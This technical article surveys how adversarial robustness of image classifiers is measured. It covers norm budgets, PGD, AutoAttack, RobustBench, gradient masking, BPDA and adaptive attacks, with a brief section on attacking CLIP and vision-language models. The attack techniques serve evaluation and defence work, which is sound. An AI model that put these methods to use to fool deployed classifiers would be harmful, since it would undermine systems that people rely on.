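With a budget of 0.4, an attacker can lighten a black background to dark grey and dim a white stroke to light grey, which leaves enough contrast to erase one digit and draw another. Tramèr and colleagues ran a published network, with a certified accuracy of 87% at this budget, on their altered digits and compared its answers with the labels that people gave. On the 100 images altered automatically, including those that people still labelled as before, its answers matched people's labels about 60% of the time (the paper gives 60% in its introduction and 63% in its results). On the 50 images altered by hand, they matched 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

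The proof behind the 87% figure is correct, but it guarantees only that the network's prediction stays the same, even when the changed image shows a different digit.

An excessive budget also affects what a network learns. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with L-infinity budgets from 0 to 0.4 and found that the larger the budget, the less often the network agreed with people on the altered digits whose label had changed. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse on these digits than an undefended network, because training had made them ignore changes that matter to people.

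A budget of 0.4 is 102/255, almost 13 times the standard budget for CIFAR-10, so the MNIST result is not by itself a reason to reject 8/255. For colour photographs, Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier findings that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10, and that 16/255 can be enough to make an ImageNet cat look like a shower curtain, another ImageNet class. Each figure is at least three times the standard budget for its dataset.

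Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested the standard CIFAR-10 budget itself in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best network reached 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, misclassifying 2,629 attacked test images. Three members of the team labelled these images and marked each answer as high or low confidence, then did the same for the clean versions. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that can process images, also labelled the attacked images.

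The three people correctly labelled an average of about 64% of the attacked images they saw. Assuming these people would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated human accuracy on the whole attacked test set at 90.46%. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four judges, or one person with high confidence, gave the original label, which left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network, so the attack had produced a convincing picture of another class. In the rest, the object had become unrecognisable.

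These figures suggest a ceiling of about 90% for the standard benchmark. In the same paper, the researchers extrapolated robust accuracy to ever larger networks and more and better training data, and it also levelled off near 90%. Removing the invalid images would raise the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, so most of its failures were genuine errors.

The estimate of the ceiling is rough, though, because it relies on only three people from one research team and nobody checked the 7,371 images. The three did only about 25 percentage points better on the clean versions, so they mislabelled roughly one clean image in nine. About three of the nearly ten points missing from the human score would therefore be missing without any attack. The attacks were aimed at the network, which biases the estimate in the other direction. An attacker who set out to mislead people might find more images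 whose label can change within the same budget. Bartoldson and colleagues say in a footnote that the figures do not show how people would do if they were the target.

An evaluator can borrow from both designs to test a new budget. The altered images can come from attacks on the most robust network available, since earlier studies cited by Bartoldson and colleagues found that these mislead people more often than attacks on other networks do. Several people from outside the team should label these images, mixed with clean ones to measure how often the labelers err on unaltered images. A few images altered by hand are also useful, because at a budget of 0.4 the automated search on MNIST missed more than half of the label changes that a person with an image editor could make.

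### When the attacker steps outside the threat model

A network trained for one threat model usually loses much of its robustness under another. *Auto-ART* (2026), a preprint about an automated testing tool, examined ten RobustBench models. Their average robust accuracy was 12.3 percentage points lower when averaged over several norms than under L-infinity attacks alone, and 23.5 points lower under the worst norm for each model. L1 attacks were consistently the most damaging to the L-infinity-trained networks that the preprint profiles in detail. This is plausible because an L1 attacker can make large changes to a few values, and training with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 never includes changes that large. The size of these drops depends on the budgets that testers choose for the other norms.

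Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks, none of which had trained on all the attacks used, with nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Besides changes limited by the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms, these included colour shifts, small movements of pixels, elastic distortions, two attacks that work through JPEG compression, and changes limited by a measure of how similar two pictures look.

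Accuracy alone would make the strongest attacks look like the worst weaknesses, so Dai and colleagues divided each network's accuracy by that of a specialist, a ResNet-18 trained on that one attack. They call the result, multiplied by 100, the competitiveness ratio:

$$\mathrm{CR}(h,P)=100\times\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}$$

Here $P$ is one attack at one strength, $\mathrm{acc}(h,P)$ is the accuracy of network $h$ under that attack, and $\mathrm{acc}^*(P)$ is the specialist's accuracy under it. If the specialist reaches 60% and the network 30%, the ratio is 50%.

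The best network, which had trained on three norms and with extra data, had an average ratio of 67.76 across all the attacks. A network trained only on L2 changes of up to 0.5, with a million synthetic images added, averaged 65.44, so robustness to a single norm carries over to a fair extent on average. It does not carry over in the worst case: when Dai and colleagues took each network's lowest ratio instead of its average, the best result was 3.30, and every network did worse than random guessing. One setting of one attack is enough to produce such a low ratio, so the lowest ratio does not describe a typical attack, but an attacker who knew about the weakness would use that setting. Attacks that move pixels were the hardest to resist, and no network had an average ratio above 38.48 on elastic distortions.

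Dai and colleagues found that remedies that work for a single norm helped less on networks trained against look-alike changes. Synthetic data raised the average ratio but left the worst case about the same, while longer training raised the average and lowered the worst case. The two smaller networks generally beat the two larger ones, which the researchers attribute to larger networks overfitting to the attacks used in training.

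Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) dropped the limits on changes in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used four ImageNet networks trained with a budget of 4/255 and searched an image generator's inputs for pictures to which two of the networks confidently gave different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each of the 1,008 pictures. Each network agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to have it disagree with another network, while the majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

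The figures near 50% are weaker evidence of a gap between networks and people than they look, because exactly one of the two networks agrees with a given person on every picture, so their average agreement has to be 50%. The experiment could have shown that one of the four networks matched people's judgments more closely than the others, but it did not. Results from 17 other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, are better evidence of a gap. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, whereas people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy were not significantly closer to people. These results don't contradict the networks' robust accuracy, because the generated pictures are not small changes to photographs.

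### The case for and against norm budgets

Norm budgets are precise. Anyone can subtract the original image from the altered one and check whether the largest difference exceeds 8/255. Laboratories that use the same budget on the same images can compare their scores directly, and researchers can prove theorems about all the changes the budget allows.

A rule such as "looks the same to a person" would fit the purpose better, but nobody can check it automatically. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building a suitable distance measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier. If a measure always placed images with the same true label closer together than images with different labels, anyone could use it to label any picture correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

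Few real attackers have any reason to stay within a norm budget. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. An attacker also doesn't need the change to be invisible if no person will look at the image. Croce and colleagues concede that resistance to small norm-bounded changes is "a necessary but not sufficient notion of robustness".

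Whether a classifier needs L-infinity robustness depends on the attacker. Where users upload files, an attacker can set every pixel, so a classifier that fails under changes of up to 8/255 per pixel has a weakness that someone could exploit immediately. At a gate with a fixed camera, an attacker may be unable to add a faint pattern to the whole image. A low L-infinity robustness score is then only indirect evidence of danger, and the evaluator learns more by testing glasses, stickers and tilted faces in front of the camera.

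## Measuring robust accuracy with attacks

Given a threat model, the evaluator must determine for each test image whether any allowed change makes the classifier wrong. Trying every change is impossible. Under a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 settings, so the number of possible images has about 3,780 digits. Exact methods that avoid trying every image do not scale to large networks either. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, so no known method solves every case quickly.

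An attack program searches for a harmful change, meaning an allowed change to an image that makes the classifier mislabel it. Any change it finds proves a failure, because anyone can check that the change is allowed and the label is wrong. But the program may miss harmful changes, so it gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose a classifier withstands every allowed change on 5,000 of 10,000 images, and the attack fails to find a harmful change on 800 of the others. The measured robust accuracy is then 58%, but the true figure is 50%.

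### From one gradient step to many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack from the panda example, moves every pixel value by the whole budget:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient value, $+1$ or $-1$. Real networks are not linear, so the gradient changes as the image is perturbed, and a direction that raises the loss at the original image may lower it a little further on.

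Projected gradient descent (PGD), the search that adversarial training uses to alter its images, recomputes the gradient after each of many smaller steps. It also serves as an attack on a finished network:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_S\big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta_t,y))\big)$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the change after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_S$ is the projection, which replaces a change outside the allowed set $S$ with the nearest one inside it. For an L-infinity budget, the projection clips every entry of $\delta$ to between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The attack also keeps the altered pixel values between 0 and 1.

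A grey image with only two pixels shows the difference between the two attacks. Both pixels start at 0.5, and the L-infinity budget is 0.1. Let $u$ and $v$ be the changes to the two pixels, and suppose that the score of the correct class exceeds the score of the only other class by

$$m = 0.5 - 4.5u - v + 30uv$$

The classifier is right as long as $m$ is positive, and the loss rises as $m$ falls. At the original image, raising either pixel lowers $m$. FGSM therefore raises both by 0.1, which gives $m = 0.5 - 0.45 - 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.25$. The classifier is still right, so an evaluator who used only FGSM would count this image as robust.

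PGD with a step size of 0.04, starting from the original image, goes as follows.

| Step | Direction for $u$ and $v$ | Change before projection | Change after projection | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up, up | (0.04, 0.04) | (0.04, 0.04) | 0.328 |
| 2 | up, down | (0.08, 0.00) | (0.08, 0.00) | 0.140 |
| 3 | up, down | (0.12, −0.04) | (0.10, −0.04) | −0.030 |

After the first step, the term $30uv$ has grown enough that raising the second pixel further would help the classifier, so PGD lowers it instead. In the third step, the first pixel exceeds the budget and the projection brings it back to 0.10, at which point the classifier is wrong.

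Under an L2 budget, the attack steps along the gradient itself, rescaled to length $\alpha$. If the resulting change is too long, the projection shortens it without altering its direction. For example, the change (0.12, −0.04) has length 0.126, so with a budget of 0.1 the projection would shorten it to about (0.095, −0.032).

### How poor settings weaken PGD

PGD has several settings, and a bad choice makes a classifier look more robust than it is. Ten steps of 0.5/255 from the original image can change a pixel value by at most 5/255, so the attack can't use all of an 8/255 budget. If the steps are too large, pixel values jump from one end of the allowed range to the other.

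PGD can also get stuck at a point where no small step raises the loss but the classifier still labels the image correctly. Evaluators therefore run it several times from random starting points and count the image as misclassified if any run succeeds. If a single run has a 20% chance of fooling the classifier, ten independent runs have an 89% chance. Restarts also help other attacks that rely on random choices. On one defence from 2020, Croce and colleagues ran a random search 30 times instead of once, and robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

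Measured robust accuracy also depends on the loss the attack uses. Training normally uses the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 doesn't change its predicted labels or its true robust accuracy. But it turns a lead of 1 for the correct class into a lead of 1,000, which makes the probabilities of the other classes too small for the computer to store. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then zero, so PGD stays where it started, and the network appears robust only because its scores are large.

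### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein, two of RobustBench's creators, published AutoAttack in 2020 so that evaluators would not have to choose these settings. It runs four attacks in a fixed order:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss. It starts with large steps and shortens them when the loss stops improving.
- APGD-DLR runs the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, which does not depend on the scale of the scores.
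- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a particular wrong label, and succeeds if that change fits the budget. It belongs to the minimum-norm attacks.
- Square Attack uses no gradient. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that bring the classifier closer to an error, so it still works where the gradient is zero or misleading.

The difference of logits ratio is

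$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. For the earlier scores of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "frog", with "cat" correct, it is $-(2-1)/(2-0) = -0.5$. If all three scores are 1,000 times as large, it is still $-0.5$.

An image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail on it. This can give a much lower figure than any single attack does. If one attack breaks images 1 to 3 out of ten and another breaks images 3 to 5, each leaves a robust accuracy of 70%, but together they leave 50%. Croce and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for averaging over attacks, since a real attacker can use whichever attack works on each image.

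To save time, each attack runs only on the images that the previous ones did not break. The documentation by Croce and colleagues gives a small example with 50 CIFAR-10 images and the first two attacks. The network labels 46 of the unaltered images correctly. APGD-CE breaks 19 of these, which leaves 27, or 54% of the 50. APGD-DLR breaks one more, so robust accuracy is 52%. A simple PGD attack on the same images had given 58%.

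The gap between PGD and AutoAttack scores varies from network to network, so PGD scores can also distort a comparison. Reznik and colleagues report both for their four ImageNet networks, on the same 1,000 images with a budget of 4/255. A ResNet-101 scored 46.5% under PGD with 100 steps and 42.2% under AutoAttack. Swin-L, a larger network with a different design, scored 63.9% and 62.3%. PGD thus overstated the weaker network's robustness by 4.3 points and the stronger network's by 1.6.

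### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench ranks networks by their robust accuracy in separate tracks, each with its own dataset and threat model. The L-infinity tracks use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (images of the same size in 100 classes) and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 also has an L2 track, and further tracks cover ordinary image corruptions. Entrants must publish a paper on their network and share its weights. The organisers then run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the submitted score. They temporarily accept entries without weights but mark them as unverified.

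Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of defence because AutoAttack can't measure them reliably:

- Networks whose gradient is zero for most inputs, for example because they round the pixel values first. A small change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, and gradient attacks have nothing to follow.
- Networks that make random choices while classifying. The gradient differs from one run to the next, and so may the label, which means that robust accuracy itself needs a different definition.
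- Networks that solve an optimisation problem for every image they classify. Computing a gradient through all the steps of that calculation is very expensive or impractical.

Most such defences make gradient attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust. But the exclusions also bias the ranking, because it would omit any defence of these kinds that did work. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this bias and say they will lift the restrictions once somebody develops a reliable standard test.

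AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of networks admitted to RobustBench. One of several signs of a misleading score is that Square Attack lowers it by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, and the program prints a warning when this happens. RobustBench also invites outsiders to submit results from adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. The leaderboard lists both the AutoAttack score and the lowest score that any attack has achieved, and it ranks networks by the latter.

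This rule has changed which network ranks first. MeanSparse, a 2024 defence, takes an adversarially trained network and adds an operation that blocks small variations in the network's internal values. The gradient is zero wherever the operation blocks them. As of April 2026, the best MeanSparse network on RobustBench scores 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but only 73.10% under an attack that computes gradients using a smooth approximation of the blocking operation. It therefore ranks second, behind the network of Bartoldson and colleagues at 73.71%.

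The robust accuracy of a 2021 defence fell further, from 71.28% to 64.20%, when a tester made adversarial images on its underlying network and transferred them to the defence. Most corrections are tiny. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 track, an outside attack called MALT lowered the leading network's score from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image in 10,000.

### How many test images are enough

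A test set is a sample, so another set of images from the same source would give a somewhat different score. The standard error of a robust accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ images is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, the same formula as for estimates of probabilistic robustness. About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the score that an unlimited supply of such images would give. The table shows this margin for a robust accuracy of 50%.

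| Test images | Standard error | 95% margin, either way |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 13.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 3.1 points |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | 1.4 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 1.0 point |

RobustBench uses all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 ImageNet images. The network that scored 52% on 50 images in the documentation scores 59.53% on the full test set. The short test used a weaker attack, which by itself should have produced a higher score, but the sample happened to be hard. The Swin-L network that scored 62.3% on Reznik and colleagues' 1,000 images scores 59.56% on RobustBench with the same budget and attack. This 2.7-point difference, which would look like progress between two papers, comes from using different samples of images.

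The margins are too wide for comparing two networks on the same images, because an image that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Whether a gap could be due to chance depends on the number of images that exactly one of the two networks classifies correctly. The leading CIFAR-10 networks, at 73.71% and 73.10%, are 61 images apart. If there are 400 such images, chance would produce a gap of up to about 39 images 95% of the time, so 61 is a real difference. If there are 2,000, chance would produce gaps of up to about 88, so 61 could be due to chance. The MeanSparse network is a modified version of the leading one, so the number may well be small, but it can't be determined from the two percentages alone. The top two networks on the ImageNet track score 59.68% and 59.56%, a gap of six images out of 5,000.

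A weak attack only raises the measured robust accuracy, and testing on more images doesn't reduce this error. A larger test set does reduce sampling error, which can raise or lower the score.

### What a report must state

Testers who report a robust accuracy should also give the dataset, the number of test images and how they chose them, the norm, the budget and the clean accuracy. They should state whether the score is absolute or relative and, for ImageNet, how they resized and cropped the images. They should also mention small differences in the budget. Several RobustBench entries, for example, have a note that they use 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255.

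For PGD, the report has to give the loss, the number and size of the steps, and the number of restarts. For AutoAttack, it has to state which of the four attacks the testers ran, because the name doesn't always mean all four. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026), for example, reports "AutoAttack" scores from only APGD-CE and APGD-DLR. Leaving out the other two saves time but omits the only one of the four that doesn't use gradients.

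Numerical precision can also affect the result. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) found that attacks were significantly stronger with 32-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. A 16-bit number has fewer digits, so rounding is more likely to erase small gradients and small pixel changes. A network tested at 16 bits may therefore appear more robust than it would at 32.

If anyone has tried an adaptive attack, the report should describe it and give the result. If nobody has, it should say so.

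### Scores on the standard benchmarks

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 186 robust networks from four RobustBench tracks, mainly to measure how much clean accuracy they lose. It used the AutoAttack column, in which a MeanSparse network ranks first on every track. The table compares its figures with the lowest scores RobustBench has recorded for the same networks.

| Track | Networks | Mean robust accuracy | Best MeanSparse network, AutoAttack | Same network, lowest recorded | Leader by lowest recorded score |
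|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 53.44% | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 76.36% | 87.28% | 84.33% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 32.12% | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 46.69% | 62.12% | 58.92% | 59.68% |

MeanSparse loses between two and just over three points on each track, and so loses first place. The last column is therefore the better guide to the state of the art. The means describe the published literature, including its failures, rather than what a practitioner could achieve now. For example, four of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks, all presented as defences, score below 2% under AutoAttack.

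Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen steadily but slowly. On RobustBench, the 2017 network by Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04%, the best network from 2021 scores 66.56%, and the current leader, from 2024, scores 73.71%. Much of the later gain came with extra training images made by image generators, 300 million of them in the leader's case.

The newest networks in Bunzel's collection date from 2024, and at least one later result is higher. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. Their largest network reached 74.97% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with a clean accuracy of 95.76%. It also beat the leaders in the table on the L2 track (86.06%) and on CIFAR-100 (44.07%).

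Generated images were essential to this. In a test with a smaller transformer, Wu and colleagues measured 56.85% accuracy under 40-step PGD after training on CIFAR-10's own images alone, and 73.77% when generated images made up 90% of the mix. Extending training from 2,000 passes through the data to 10,000 also raised the largest network's score from 72.17% to 74.97%. RobustBench did not list these networks in April 2026, so the scores come from the team's own AutoAttack runs. The networks use a standard design with no added operation that would hide gradients, which makes a drop like MeanSparse's less likely, though an outside test would be better evidence.

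On ImageNet, the largest jump also comes from outside the leaderboard. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) presents AdvXL, which trains first with weak attacks that need little compute and then for a shorter time with strong ones. A network with a billion weights, trained this way on a billion images, reached an L-infinity robust accuracy of 71.0% under AutoAttack, more than 11 points above RobustBench's leader. By Bunzel's count, 29 of the 30 ImageNet networks on RobustBench used no extra training data, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from the method and how much from the additional images, and few organisations could repeat the experiment to find out.

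### Vision-language models as classifiers

CLIP, the network trained to match images with captions, can classify pictures without any training on the classes, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP converts the picture and the captions into lists of numbers. It then chooses the class whose caption has the list most similar to the picture's. These similarities serve as class scores, so PGD and AutoAttack work on CLIP as they do on any other classifier.

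Without adversarial training, CLIP has practically no robustness. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* measured its average clean accuracy on eight datasets at 61.4%. Under 100-step PGD with a budget of 4/255, its accuracy was 0.0% on all eight. Training on a huge, varied set of images evidently does not by itself make a classifier robust.

Further training on adversarial examples can raise robust accuracy substantially. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports AutoAttack results on 15 datasets, where the original CLIP averaged 2.69% and the best retrained version averaged 43.85%. The retrained network's accuracy varied widely between datasets. It kept 86.67% on STL10, which has ten broad classes much like those of CIFAR-10, but only 9.02% on a set of aircraft models. Telling similar aircraft apart depends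 on fine detail, which a small change to the image can easily disturb. Anyone evaluating such a network for use should measure its robustness on the intended classes instead of relying on the average.

The type of training data also seems to matter. A common method, TeCoA, retrains CLIP on adversarial images with class labels. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) trained only on COCO's captioned photographs and reports average gains over label-based methods of about 12 points at a budget of 2/255 and 6.5 points at 4/255. It tested 1,000 random images per dataset, so each dataset's score has a margin of error of up to three points, but the averages are more precise.

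Retraining may not be necessary. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026), a method that needs no further training averaged 48.4% over 16 datasets, effectively tied with TeCoA at 48.2%. TeCoA averaged only 37.62% in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, because studies of CLIP differ in datasets, budgets and attacks. Comparisons are only safe within a single paper until these studies share a protocol as strict as RobustBench's.

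Models that answer questions about an image in free text are harder to score because they don't choose from a fixed list of labels. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, attacked two of them with PGD and counted correct answers to questions about photographs. Llama 3.2 Vision answered fewer questions correctly than LLaVA-1.5 before the attack but lost less accuracy under it, especially when the changes to the image were large. This result compares the models' robustness in question answering, so it can't be used as a measure of robust accuracy on ImageNet or CIFAR-10.

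## Checking whether a robustness score is too high

When an attack finds no adversarial example for an image, either none exists within the perturbation budget or the attack missed it. Attacks most often miss adversarial examples because of gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient useless for finding them but doesn't remove them. This raises measured robust accuracy without changing true robust accuracy.

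### How gradient masking works

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the network. Take a one-pixel image with value 0.52, and let the correct class lead by $m = 5.6 - 10u$, where $u$ is the rounded value. Rounding gives $u = 0.5$ and $m = 0.6$, so the classifier is right. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can raise the pixel to 0.551, which rounds to 0.6. Then $m$ is $-0.4$ and the classifier is wrong. But a tiny change to 0.52 doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient there is zero. PGD starting from the original image therefore stays at 0.52 and misses this attack.

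*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three forms of gradient masking that result from a defence's design, and gives a way to attack each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because of a step such as rounding or because of numerical errors. The attacker runs the defence unchanged to get the classifier's answer, but swaps the troublesome step for a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Athalye and his co-authors call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). If the step $g$ returns roughly the image it received, as rounding and JPEG compression do, the attacker can simply leave it out of the gradient calculation:

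$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

In the one-pixel example, the gradient of $m$ at $u = 0.5$ is $-10$, so the attacker now knows to raise the pixel, and a single step of 8/255 is enough. On a real network, each approximate gradient is slightly inaccurate, so the attack often needs more steps than usual.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices. One defence from 2018 resized each image from 299 pixels across to a random size of up to 330, then placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. A change that fools the classifier under one combination may fail under the next. An attack can get around this by averaging the gradient over several random draws at every step, a method called Expectation over Transformation. Athalye and colleagues found that ten draws per step gave useful gradients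 against another random defence.

Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence processes the image in a long loop. Over 100 rounds, multiplying the gradient by 0.8 each time shrinks it to about two ten-billionths of its original size, while multiplying it by 1.25 makes it about five billion times larger. An attacker can use BPDA to bypass the loop, or search only among images that the loop leaves unchanged.

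Masking can also arise by accident during training. *Auto-ART* cites a 2025 finding that even TRADES, a standard form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some settings of batch size, learning rate and the relative weight of its two loss terms. So an evaluator can't rule out masking just because a defence has no rounding, randomness or loop.

### Nine defences from 2018

Athalye and colleagues tested these attacks on nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose every paper that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, including one whose method detected adversarial examples and was not strictly a defence. Seven of the nine methods relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of these seven completely and the other partly, under each paper's own threat model.

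The table gives the cases with a clear figure from before and after.

| Defence | Form of masking | Accuracy in the first test | Accuracy in the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| The same with adversarial training | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations, such as rebuilding the picture from patches of clean images | Shattered and stochastic | over 60% | 0% |
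| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% of initially correct images | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards more probable pictures | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

The encoding in the second row appeared to add more than 30 points, but it made the network less robust. Adversarial training without it kept 47% accuracy in the same study. The designers had trained the network against an attack that the encoding weakened, and the network had not learned to resist a better one.

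In their own paper, images made to fool a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. An attacker with full knowledge of the network should do at least as well as one without it, so the white-box attack must have missed some adversarial examples.

The partly broken defence, Defense-GAN, kept 55% accuracy under attack on handwritten digits. Athalye and colleagues showed that adversarial examples exist even among the images its generator can produce, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real version changes them slightly because its search is imperfect, and these changes made the attack fail on many images. The 55% is therefore poor evidence for the idea behind the defence.

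Both papers whose claims survived used adversarial training. One was by Mądry and colleagues. The other reported a robustness score of only about 16% at roughly half the budget, and that score held up because it had already been measured with a strong attack.

Only four of the nine papers whose defences were retested had released complete source code. Carlini and colleagues report that re-implementing the defences took five times as long as evaluating their security.

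### A sequence of checks

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist of common evaluation flaws in 2019, but called its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They warn that following it blindly is likely to do harm, because each item has to suit the defence being tested. The checks below start with easy ones and end with the most demanding, and several come from the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list.

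1. Increase the number of steps and random restarts until the score stops falling. If it keeps falling, the first attack stopped too soon. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, and they reject limits on the attacker's computing time. A defence that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one has not become more robust.

2. Raise the budget in stages. Accuracy should fall as the budget grows. With an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every CIFAR-10 picture into the same uniform grey, which gets a single label, so robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. With a budget of 1, the attacker can replace any picture with any other, and true robust accuracy is zero unless the classifier gives every image the same label. A higher score at either budget proves that the attack is failing.

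3. Compare FGSM with PGD. If the single step fools the classifier more often than the many small ones, PGD is probably getting stuck.

4. Run attacks that don't use the target's gradient. These include Square Attack, adversarial images made on another network, and 100,000 or more random changes per image. If they succeed on images where PGD fails, the gradient is misleading PGD. Transferred images exposed the 2021 defence on RobustBench that lost seven points.

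5. Change the loss, for example from cross-entropy to the difference of logits ratio. A clear drop means that the first loss gave the attack poor directions. According to *Auto-ART*, Guo and others found a related fault that they call imbalanced gradients, where one term of the loss dominates the gradient and steers the attack away from better changes.

6. Run AutoAttack and read its warnings. If it warns that Square Attack lowered the score after the gradient attacks had finished, the AutoAttack score is too uncertain to report alone.

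7. Design an adaptive attack. If it lowers the score, the lower figure replaces the old one, whatever the earlier checks showed.

No single check catches every fault. The next table shows the checks applied to the one-pixel rounding defence. PGD starts from the original image unless noted.

| Check | Result | Reveals the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| More PGD steps | The gradient stays at zero and the pixel doesn't move | No |
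| 100 random restarts | Each start has a 2% chance of rounding to 0.6, so at least one does with a probability of 89% | Probably |
| Larger budget | PGD fails at every budget, even 1 | Yes |
| FGSM against PGD | Both leave the pixel where it is | No |
| 100,000 random changes | About 2,000 of them fool the classifier | Yes |
| Different loss | The gradient is still zero | No |
| BPDA | The first step fools the classifier | Yes |

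Random changes work well here only because there is one pixel. With thousands of values, a random change rarely points in a harmful direction. If random search beats PGD on a real image, something is badly wrong with the gradient. If random search fails, that is only weak evidence that the image is safe.

### How to build an adaptive attack

An adaptive attacker knows exactly how the defence works and is limited only by the threat model. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) documents such attacks on thirteen defences. For each one, the researchers first read the paper proposing the defence for reasons it might still be vulnerable. In most cases they then wrote a loss that gradient descent could follow to an adversarial example, chose a method to minimise it, and revised both after seeing where the attack failed.

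The loss that an attack optimises has to cover the whole defence. Suppose a classifier comes with a detector that rejects suspicious images. If the attack is optimised only to produce a wrong label, the detector may reject the resulting images, which makes the combination look robust. An adaptive attack adds the detector's score to the loss to find images that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts.

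Athalye and colleagues say that the attack should come after the designers have fixed every detail of the defence, and they compare this attack to the final evaluation on test data. If the designers change the defence in response, they need a new attack that accounts for the change.

The idea behind a defence may still have value after an adaptive attack breaks the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* says of its own thirteen cases that some versions of the techniques may well improve robustness. An unsuccessful attack is harder to interpret, because one working attack is enough to break a defence, so the defender has to show that none can work. Readers can judge a failed attempt only if the report describes what the attackers tried.

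### Recent scores that fell

Shattered gradients still inflate scores, as they did for MeanSparse, a 2024 defence that blocks small variations inside a network. An attack based on the same idea as BPDA lowered its CIFAR-10 score by about two points. The drop is small compared with those of 2018 because the underlying network was adversarially trained, so most of its robustness did not depend on gradient masking.

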